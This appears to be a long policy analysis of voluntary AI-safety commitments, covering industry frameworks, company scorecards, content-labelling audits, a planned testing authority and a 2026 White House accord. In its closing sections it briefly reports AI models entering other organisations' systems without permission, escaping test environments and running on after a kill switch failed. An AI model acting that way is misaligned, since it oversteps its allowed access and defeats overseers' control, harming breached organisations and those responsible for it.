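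Several participants thought voluntary guidance had little force by itself. One industry interviewee who had worked on voluntary commitments said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", but found them useful for learning why companies sign up. A policymaker said that companies love NIST because it can't enforce its guidelines, so they can claim to comply whatever they are doing.

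One civil society interviewee said the Partnership was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought there was just enough distance between the two. If the Partnership did too much for industry, it would lose its reason to exist. The interviewee saw the same conflict of interest as the Partnership's critics but still considered the work worthwhile.

Commercial interests can block even a modest rule. A media participant said that platforms and broadcasters closely guard every part of the screen, which makes it hard to agree on one standard label for AI-made content. A label takes up space a company could use for something else, and it might make users trust a post less. An industry interviewee was surprised by how hard it was for companies to reach even minimal agreement. When companies disagree, civil society members may find allies among them.

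Participants nevertheless thought that voluntary guidance could appear sooner than a law and let companies try out a rule before legislators adopt it. They also thought regular conversations could build enough trust for people to stop repeating their employers' official positions. Some thought that taking part could embolden employees to argue for better practices at work. For instance, an engineer who wants to label AI images may more easily persuade a manager if competitors have endorsed the practice.

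Many of them said that voluntary guidance couldn't replace regulation and was valuable largely as evidence for future laws. This strategy may be risky, because in the experiments on environmental programmes, voluntary action reduced officials' support for regulation. A well-tested voluntary rule could make a law easier to write but also make it seem less urgent.

Leibowicz has worked at the Partnership since it began, led both projects and knew several of the people she interviewed. She did the research in her own time for a doctorate at the University of Oxford, and says the Partnership had no editorial control over it. She discloses all of this and acknowledges that the study could have become publicity for her employer.

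The complaints that voluntary commitments don't work are fairly credible, because a member of staff has little reason to invent them. Praise for the Partnership's independence deserves more caution, because interviewees were speaking to someone who worked there and whom they might work with again. As she argues, her position may also have made them more open, because she was a colleague who already understood the disputes.

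The choice of interviewees probably matters more than the interviewer. Leibowicz gave priority to people who had taken part in both projects, and several others declined because of employer constraints. Access Now took part in neither project. The study therefore mostly records the views of people who stayed and were free to talk. It identifies them only by sector, and the companies involved ranged from Google, Meta and OpenAI to much smaller firms such as Respeecher, so readers can't tell whether the industry employee who dismissed voluntary commitments worked for a frontier developer.

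Testimony from members and staff is still the best available evidence on some questions, because only they can explain why a member resigned, what a company feared in a negotiation, or why a working group dropped a proposal before writing it down. Even on these questions, they may give the reason that reflects best on them.

Testimony from members and staff is much weaker evidence about a company's conduct. Suppose an employee says the Framework persuaded her company to label its AI images. She knows that she cited it in a meeting and that the company later added the labels, but she may not know that the legal department had already recommended them because of a coming law. An employee at another company might make the opposite mistake and dismiss the Framework because nobody mentioned it in her meetings, although her chief executive had read it.

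### The Synthetic Media Framework

The Framework is a better test of the Partnership than facial recognition, because companies did agree to something. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that create synthetic media, distribute it or build tools for it. It covers transparency, consent and the difference between responsible and harmful uses. One suggestion is to attach information about where content came from, for instance with a hidden watermark or signed data in the file.

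Supporters also had to publish a case study on how they had applied the Framework to a real situation, and they did. The Partnership published 16 case studies in 2024, including one of its own. The last three came in 2025 from Google and two civil society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa. In total, 18 outside supporters contributed case studies, including Adobe, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

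Perfect compliance is less impressive when the task is easy, as Downs and colleagues illustrated with orchestras. Each organisation could choose a favourable example for its case study, and writing one takes a large company very little effort. Still, outsiders learn more from published case studies than from a signature on a pledge. A journalist can use them to ask why a company labels one product and not another.

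The first 11 case studies dealt with transparency, consent and harmful or responsible uses. One described how the BBC had used face swapping to hide the identities of people it interviewed. The next five were about direct disclosure, which means telling an audience, through a label or another signal, that AI has made or changed what they are seeing. The organisations described their own conduct. Leibowicz and Christian Cardona, both on the staff of the Partnership, which had written the Framework, wrote the analysis of the first 11 cases.

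The BBC example shows what would count as a constraint. Suppose a broadcaster had planned to swap a witness's face without telling viewers, but added a notice because of the Framework, even though it expected the notice to put some viewers off. The Framework would then have constrained the broadcaster. If the broadcaster's existing editorial rules already required the notice, the Framework would only have described good practice. A case study would need to say what the organisation intended before it consulted the Framework, and ideally include a document from that time.

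The Partnership's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 don't name a product that a company withdrew, delayed or redesigned because of the Framework. They describe how organisations are implementing or exploring the Framework, and quote an OpenAI employee who calls it beneficial for working out ways to address global challenges together. An individual case study may record a smaller change, but the Partnership would probably advertise a clear success.

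Even a clear change would be hard to credit to the Framework, because supporters had other reasons to act. By 2020, Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and The New York Times were working on ways to record the origin of images, an effort that became the C2PA standard. AI companies' July 2023 pledges to the White House covered ways to identify AI-generated content, and the EU's AI Act later made some labelling compulsory. A company that added labels in 2024 could have been responding to any of these. The Framework may still have helped by giving companies a common vocabulary, or by making them aware of civil society's objections before they chose a design.

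Some interviewees also doubted that labelling was the right goal. An industry participant told Leibowicz that, amid the hype about AI, people "just want to see that you've labeled it". But a label that shows only whether AI was involved can miss harmful deception. A rule requiring such labels would not cover an old photograph with a false caption, though it might cover a harmless picture whose colours an AI tool has corrected. A company could follow the rule at little expense without addressing the main problem. Independent audits can at least check whether the labels appear, a check the case studies leave to the companies.

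The Partnership has recognised that it needs better evidence of results. At its 2026 forum in Geneva, it announced a public tracker, where organisations will report what they have done about responsible AI, and an independent annual assessment of whether those actions work. The tracker will have the same weakness as the case studies, since a company can leave out anything it would rather not discuss. Outsiders could learn more from the annual assessment if it recorded each company's practices before the company adopted a piece of guidance, and also followed similar companies that never adopted it. The companies would have to open their earlier decisions to scrutiny, and the Partnership would have to publish the results even if they embarrassed a donor.

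## What AI companies did after making joint commitments

Wang and colleagues scored 16 AI companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers chose the questions, so a company couldn't leave out a promise it had failed to keep.

The companies made eight commitments, which ranged from red-teaming their models to supporting work on problems such as climate change. One was to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

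One indicator asked whether a company limited access to its model weights to staff whose jobs required it. Google got the point because its access controls let in only people with a business need. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had said that it restricted its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to authorised employees, but it got a zero because controlling access to infrastructure isn't the same as controlling access to weights. Anthropic also got a zero because it had described tools for managing access without saying that they restricted access to the weights. All three companies may have had similar controls. Each indicator was worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total, so a few extra words on a security page could move a company past a competitor.

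The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Apple signed alone in July 2024, so it had only five months to publish anything before the researchers' cut-off.

The table gives the average for each commitment. The separate figures for companies inside and outside the Frontier Model Forum are calculated from the published scores.

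| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-team models | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
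| Protect model weights | 23% | 44% | 10% |

The high score for marking AI-made content is misleading, because half of the companies made no audio or images and got the points automatically. The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17 and 23 percent, and either would be the lowest for any commitment. They differ only because Palantir, a data analysis company, gets no points for this commitment in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

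A company could have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, since the details might help a thief. The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse. A bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to publicize it.

### Why the Forum's members scored highest

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The Forum may have made its members behave better, but it may also have attracted companies that were already better prepared, or its members may publish more.

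Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Two of the 30 indicators were about sharing information with other companies, and Forum membership was generally enough to earn both points. Without those two indicators, members would average 73 percent and the other companies 42 percent, so the gap would shrink from about 34 percentage points to 30. The points were also generous, because the researchers stopped collecting evidence in December 2024 and the Forum's members didn't sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025. Members may have shared information informally before then, but membership alone doesn't prove it.

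The timing slightly supports the idea that the Forum changed its members. Its four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged 78 percent, while Amazon and Meta, which joined ten months later in May 2024, both scored 67 percent. But companies that start a safety body are probably the ones that already take safety most seriously, and the founders set up the Forum in the same month that they signed the White House commitments. Nobody had scored them beforehand, so we can't tell whether they improved.

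A selection effect would explain the results at least as well, because the Forum's entry requirements favour companies that would have scored well without joining. Inflection AI, the one first-round signatory outside the Forum, scored only 37 percent, but it is a poor comparison because Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. The other six first-round signatories were all Forum members, so the higher scores of early signatories and of Forum members are largely the same finding.

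Company size can't explain much, since Apple and Nvidia are far larger than Anthropic, yet Apple came last and Nvidia scored 50 percent. Publishing habits are a better explanation, because developers of frontier models usually release long technical reports with them. But if Forum members were only better at publishing, their lead should have been largest on public reporting. They led by 27 points there and by 50 on red-teaming. Companies also had to publish an account of their red-teaming to earn a point for it, so disclosure could still explain the difference. Even so, the larger lead on red-teaming suggests that members were doing more testing, perhaps because their models were more capable and gave them more to test.

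Selection therefore seems the most likely main explanation, with disclosure contributing somewhat. The Forum may also have had some effect, but scores from a single date can't isolate it.

### What the Forum can require of its members

A company has to show a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute before it can join the Frontier Model Forum. But the Forum's *Annual Report* describes no audits of existing members and no procedure for expelling one whose safety work gets worse.

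Under the March 2025 agreement, members can share information about vulnerabilities, such as a new way to get around a model's safeguards; threats, such as a group trying to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A company that tells its rivals its new model has a dangerous ability may reveal how advanced the model is, so this could disadvantage it more than anything else members do for each other. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't see how often a company shares something it would rather have kept to itself.

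The Forum's publications mostly concern safety frameworks, in which a developer says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Forum has published briefs and technical reports on thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments. One brief, from May 2025, describes an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities may call for further tests or stronger safeguards. A developer's safety staff can cite the brief when arguing with their managers, but it doesn't oblige the developer to delay a release.

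The Forum has also paid for research that other people can use. Its four founders and several philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that the Forum has managed directly since 2025. One grant supported a 322-question test on practical problems in virus research, and regulators and academics can use the test as well as developers. The companies might not have paid for such a test on their own, because their competitors would have benefited too. But $12 million is a small sum for these companies, and paying for a test doesn't commit a company to act on the results.

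### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

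At least ten of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that the Chinese signatory Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had none. It also urged the French signatory Mistral to publish a full one.

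Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the summit, so the commitments can't be why those three wrote one, though Google may have hurried to be ready. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived, and it is unlikely that all six chose that month independently. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary joint commitment made AI companies do something, although xAI's document was only a draft and writing a framework is much easier than obeying one.

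How much a framework constrains a company depends on its thresholds, which the company sets itself. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that answers more than 60 percent of the questions in a virology test, and its next model answers 65 percent. It could delay the model, but it could also raise the threshold to 70 percent, replace the test or decide that its safeguards make the result acceptable. The Seoul commitments give no one outside the company the power to object.

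The Future of Life Institute found weaknesses in frameworks that the companies had updated by mid-2026. Some lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. OpenAI's leadership could override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could stop a release without senior executives' approval. xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to deployment decisions, so it could release a model as planned even if the model crossed one.

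The companies later published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. These improvements are therefore weaker evidence of the Seoul commitments' effect than the burst of publications in February 2025.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The most demanding promise in any framework is to stop development. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't meet safety standards it had set in advance. It removed that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

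A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, it loses money and influence while the public faces much the same danger from its rivals. Anthropic's old promise may also never have been credible, because the company would have come under enormous pressure to break it, so a weaker promise that it will keep can be worth more than the stronger one.

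But the new condition is least useful when developers are close together. Suppose four developers each promise to pause if their model becomes too dangerous, but only if they are at least six months ahead of everyone else. Only one company at a time can have that lead. If all four are within three months of each other, none has to pause, however dangerous their models are, whereas unconditional promises would require all four to pause if their models became too dangerous.

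Rivalry also weakened agreements in the coalition models, but gradually, whereas Anthropic's condition can remove the obligation entirely as soon as a competitor catches up. The condition is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead. Nobody has the authority to rule on whether the two are compatible.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some of the four companies made their promises depend on what competitors did. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had made public commitments in Seoul, but neither their membership nor those commitments prevented the retreat.

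In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. In each case, several well-resourced companies in different countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop together on identical terms that outsiders could verify. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

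Those conditions could be a way to sound responsible without risking anything, since each company can wait indefinitely for the others. They could also be sincere, in which case a consortium with inspectors could assure each company that its rivals had stopped. Companies could show they were sincere by agreeing now to the inspections a joint pause would need.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

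The Future of Life Institute compares companies with an absolute standard, whereas Wang and colleagues compared them with their own promises. For its Summer 2026 index, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. It drew on public documents, test results and a survey sent to the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in each area from A to F. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

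| Company | Forum member | Signed in Seoul in 2024 | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | No | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
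| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | Yes | F | F (0.33) |

The four Forum members again came first, as we would expect from selection. The Seoul commitments seem to have made less difference. Among the five companies outside the Forum, the three that signed in Seoul averaged 0.62 and the two that didn't averaged 0.67. Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but outsiders could have learned very little about a company's score two years later from whether it signed in Seoul. Mistral, which came last, also signed Europe's Code of Practice.

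OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had lower overall grades than in the previous edition, and only Meta had a higher one. Some of the decline may reflect the two indicators the institute added, on major safety incidents and military use of AI, rather than worse conduct.

The institute campaigns on AI policy, so it is not a neutral judge. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's campaign, even if it manages its own models carefully.

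That indicator can't explain the ranking, though. It is one of ten in one of six areas, so with equal weights it would be worth at most about 0.07 points, while the gaps between the top five companies are all at least 0.27. The institute's outlook probably matters more for how harsh the grades are. Several reviewers have publicly warned about extreme risks from AI or campaigned for regulation, and a panel with different views might have given Anthropic a B or an A for the same evidence. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

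Disclosure affects this index as well. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and they took the top five places. Answering earns credit by itself and gives the reviewers evidence they lack for other companies. A company that did the same safety work but didn't answer the survey would probably get a lower grade.

The two assessments still rank the companies they share in nearly the same order. Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI first, followed by Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the institute's reviewers differed only in putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Because the two groups reached similar rankings from different questions, the differences between companies are probably real. Even the top grades are low, which is consistent with a market in which the most careful companies are only somewhat more careful than the rest.

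### Labels on AI-made images and videos

Outsiders can test some promises without relying on a company's documents. For example, anyone can test a promise to label AI-made images by making an image with an AI tool, posting it and seeing whether a label appears.

The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a consortium of technology and media companies. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* explains how the standard works. A tool that creates an image attaches signed data to the file, recording where the image came from and any edits. If someone alters the data, the signature no longer matches. When a user posts the image, a social media platform can read the data and add a visible label.

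Companies have adopted the standard widely. By the end of 2024, six of the eight White House signatories that made audio or images had seats on C2PA's steering committee, and Wang and colleagues gave all six the maximum score for marking their content. The six included Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026. By then it had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-made, using C2PA data, watermarks and labels added by users (C2PA, 2026).

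The three billion figure doesn't show how many AI-made items TikTok missed. TikTok would have missed about 6% of them if users had posted 3.2 billion, but two-thirds if they had posted 9 billion.

In an October 2025 test, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported a smaller test, in which only one of the eight apps told users that the video wasn't real.

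Alexios Mantzarlis repeated the larger test in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, which Indicator published in March 2026. He made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms, all of which had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 percent.

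LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that Mantzarlis had made with OpenAI's tools, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media. All their failures therefore involved content from Google's or Meta's tools, although both companies sit on C2PA's steering committee and Google owns YouTube. Those tools may have marked their output in ways that the platforms didn't read. The results for OpenAI's content still show that reliable labelling was possible in early 2026.

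These tests used fresh material from three well-known companies, so they don't measure what share of all AI-made content carries a label. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined what users find when they search and reported labels on about half of the AI-made content on TikTok and 23 percent on Instagram. The Instagram figure is consistent with the upload tests but adds little evidence, because it represents three of only 13 posts.

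Technical weaknesses are part of the explanation. A screenshot removes C2PA data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that saving a video from OpenAI's Sora tool with a right-click, instead of the download button, also produced a copy without the data. When the reporter gave OpenAI's own chatbot a video that still had the data OpenAI had attached, ChatGPT failed to detect it.

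Invisible watermarks are harder to remove from some kinds of content than from others. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested systems from Google and Meta by altering their output in ordinary ways, such as compressing an image or paraphrasing a text. They could still detect the watermark in 19 of 20 altered images and videos, but in only 1 of 20 altered texts and audio clips. They tested only five originals for each system. Even so, the fragility of watermarks does not seem to excuse failing to label unaltered images.

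Commercial incentives probably matter too. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, whether or not the watermark works well, but may lose users if it marks its content more thoroughly than its rivals do. C2PA membership is attractive for a similar reason, since a large company can join the committee and help write the specification at little cost, even if it goes on to label little of its content.

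Meta is the clearest case of a company that may have kept its written commitment while leaving most users no better informed. Instagram labelled only about one in seven AI-made images, even though Meta had a full score for marking AI-made content, a seat on C2PA's steering committee and a published case study as a supporter of the Partnership on AI's Synthetic Media Framework. This didn't necessarily break Meta's promise to the White House, which covered marking content and building tools to detect it, but not showing labels on social media.

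### What public scoring misses

The labelling audits are unusual because the auditors knew how every post should have been labelled. People who score a company's documents have no such check, so they can miss good work that the company keeps secret or award points for a policy that its staff ignore. External auditors, such as those that signers of the 2026 White House accord agreed to hire, could catch both errors if the companies gave them enough access.

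A score can also leave out bad conduct that is already public. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, journalism and outside research, so that companies would be responsible for their own scores. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two organisations that fight child abuse, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some of that abuse. This made the scoring consistent, but a company could raise its score by starting a new programme without stopping a harmful practice.

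It is harder still to work out what a company would have done without the commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for instance, but a company that wants to sell a model has to describe it anyway. The researchers also looked for evidence from the beginning of 2023 onward, so a company could earn points for things it did before it made any commitment. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but it had launched its bounty programme in April 2023, three months before it signed.

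Dating each practice would help show whether the commitments led to it. If a company with 24 points had already earned 18 when it signed, the commitments could have prompted at most the other six, though they might also have kept the company from later dropping practices that earned the 18. Researchers could then check whether similar companies that never signed adopted the newer practices at about the same time.

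OpenAI developed a watermark for text but withheld it for years. Nemecek and colleagues report that when OpenAI deployed one in 2026, it did so only in the European Union or for users who opted in. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made text in a machine-readable form, while the White House commitments covered only audio and images. OpenAI therefore didn't break its American commitment, but it applied the watermark by default only where a law required it, even though it had the technology to do so everywhere.

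## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the White House accord

Unlike the European rule on marking AI-made text, the two main American schemes of 2026 for overseeing frontier developers are not backed by law. They are the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI).

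### From Hassabis's proposal to the reported plan

The authority began as Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a federally supervised US body that would test the most capable models before release. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before launch, The Indian Express reported in *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. The body would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary.

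The voluntary stage might have changed little. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that the US government was already pressing developers to hand over models a month before release. But Hassabis wanted the tests to become compulsory once they had proved reliable, so that a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. That would be a clear constraint, since a developer could not release a model that failed in its largest market.

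OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. The Information's account of the body's name, its timetable and the decision to go ahead without government oversight relies on unnamed sources, who said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan, who had not verified the report independently, adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to other reports, the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

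One news aggregator has described the authority as already launched. No established news outlet appeared to have confirmed this by early December 2026, so the authority is best treated as still planned.

If the reports are right, the plan no longer includes a federal supervisor, and nobody has said that a model would need the authority's approval to enter the American market. Without a supervisor or an approval requirement, a company that disliked a test result could leave the authority and release its model anyway.

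### How FINRA works

FINRA's power starts with the Securities Exchange Act, a federal law requiring nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA. More than 3,000 firms belong. A firm that resigned in protest at a new rule would have to give up its business with the public.

FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can demand documents and testimony from a firm or its brokers, and can bar a broker who refuses. Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. A hearing officer and two people from the industry usually decide the rest, and the losing side can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

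FINRA's penalties include fines, suspensions, permanent bars and expulsion. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading company Robinhood $57 million, then its largest fine, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Expulsion is a much greater threat, because an expelled firm can't simply stay in business without FINRA membership.

The SEC approves most changes to FINRA's rules and can amend the rules itself. It also inspects FINRA, hears appeals against FINRA's decisions and can revoke its registration. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was wary of letting a private body put a company out of business on its own. A voluntary AI body would be less likely to face this objection, but only because an expelled developer could keep selling its models.

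A regulator with compulsory membership and regular inspections can still fail to examine the activity that causes harm. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business largely outside their authority. The SEC had authority over that business and missed the fraud too. An AI authority that tested models only before their public release could have a similar gap, because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

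| Feature | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | No law requires it; admission rules undecided |
| Funding | Mostly fees from member firms | Not announced; Hassabis suggested mostly industry money |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None in the reported plan |
| Board | More public members than industry members | Not announced |
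| Inspections | Regular examinations, with power to demand documents and testimony | Standards for testing and for auditors reported; rights of access not announced |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, bars and expulsion | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then the federal courts | Not announced |
| Publicity | Publishes disciplinary actions and brokers' records | Not announced |

Even an exact copy of FINRA would work differently with so few members. FINRA loses very little income when it expels one of its 3,000 firms. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of the AI authority's budget, expelling one of them would cut its funding by a third. People from the industry would also struggle to judge a member fairly, since most of those with the right expertise would work for the accused company or a direct rival.

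According to The Straits Times, Hassabis wrote that an AI body would need "substantial" funding to attract technical talent and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing requires. FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year, over 300 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. Companies would have less influence over the results if they paid several years in advance than if they could cut off the money after a bad report.

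### What six companies agreed with the White House

The accord is only two pages long, but it is a finished text and so has fewer gaps than the planned authority. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

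One clause says that companies should make sure their models don't hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. It came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed that some of their models had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

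| Commitment in the accord | Dates agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment | Announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
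| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the controls and receives reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work without knowing what to measure the company against. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar weakness in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June proposal for a federal framework. It argued that the obligations OpenAI listed, including audits, have to be met in sequence and depend on prerequisites the proposal didn't state.

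No government agency will appoint the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't specify a single testing method. Each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

The accord calls for independent assessments without defining independence or specifying who is qualified to conduct them. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit. The gaps Desai describes are real, although she runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter requirements for auditors.

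The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them. The committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problems, but outsiders won't be able to tell whether the problems have been fixed. The committee may also have limited independence. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the committee's directors need his support to keep their seats.

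A company can also overrule its internal team. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A team with direct access to the board committee could raise such concerns there, which is an improvement if the committee listens.

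A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Missing a deadline agreed with the White House could still be awkward, especially for a company that sells to the federal government.

The administration has people who could follow up. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force hasn't announced what it would do to a company that hid an incident.

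The accord covers a model's training as well as its release, so it is broader than Hassabis's proposed tests. An incident on 20 September shows why the broader scope matters. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. An auditor who had tested the switch beforehand might have found the fault, whereas a test of the finished model could have come too late.

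Some signatories would probably have hired outside evaluators anyway. Two weeks before the signing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to developers so they could verify safety measures. The accord is more likely to change companies that had shown less interest in outside scrutiny, such as xAI. Outsiders could check this by asking each company what work its auditors do now that nobody was doing for it before September.

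### The Paris and Dumfries House texts

Other texts have attracted broader support because they require less of signatories. More than 1,000 governments, companies and civil society groups have endorsed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in 2018. Its nine principles concern hacking and other online threats, and it has no auditors or penalties.

The Dumfries House Principles also require little. They grew out of a meeting of AI company leaders that King Charles held in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation published them. The White House accord is also voluntary, but it includes dates, so journalists will have something specific to ask about on 1 January.

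### Why the companies want to do it themselves

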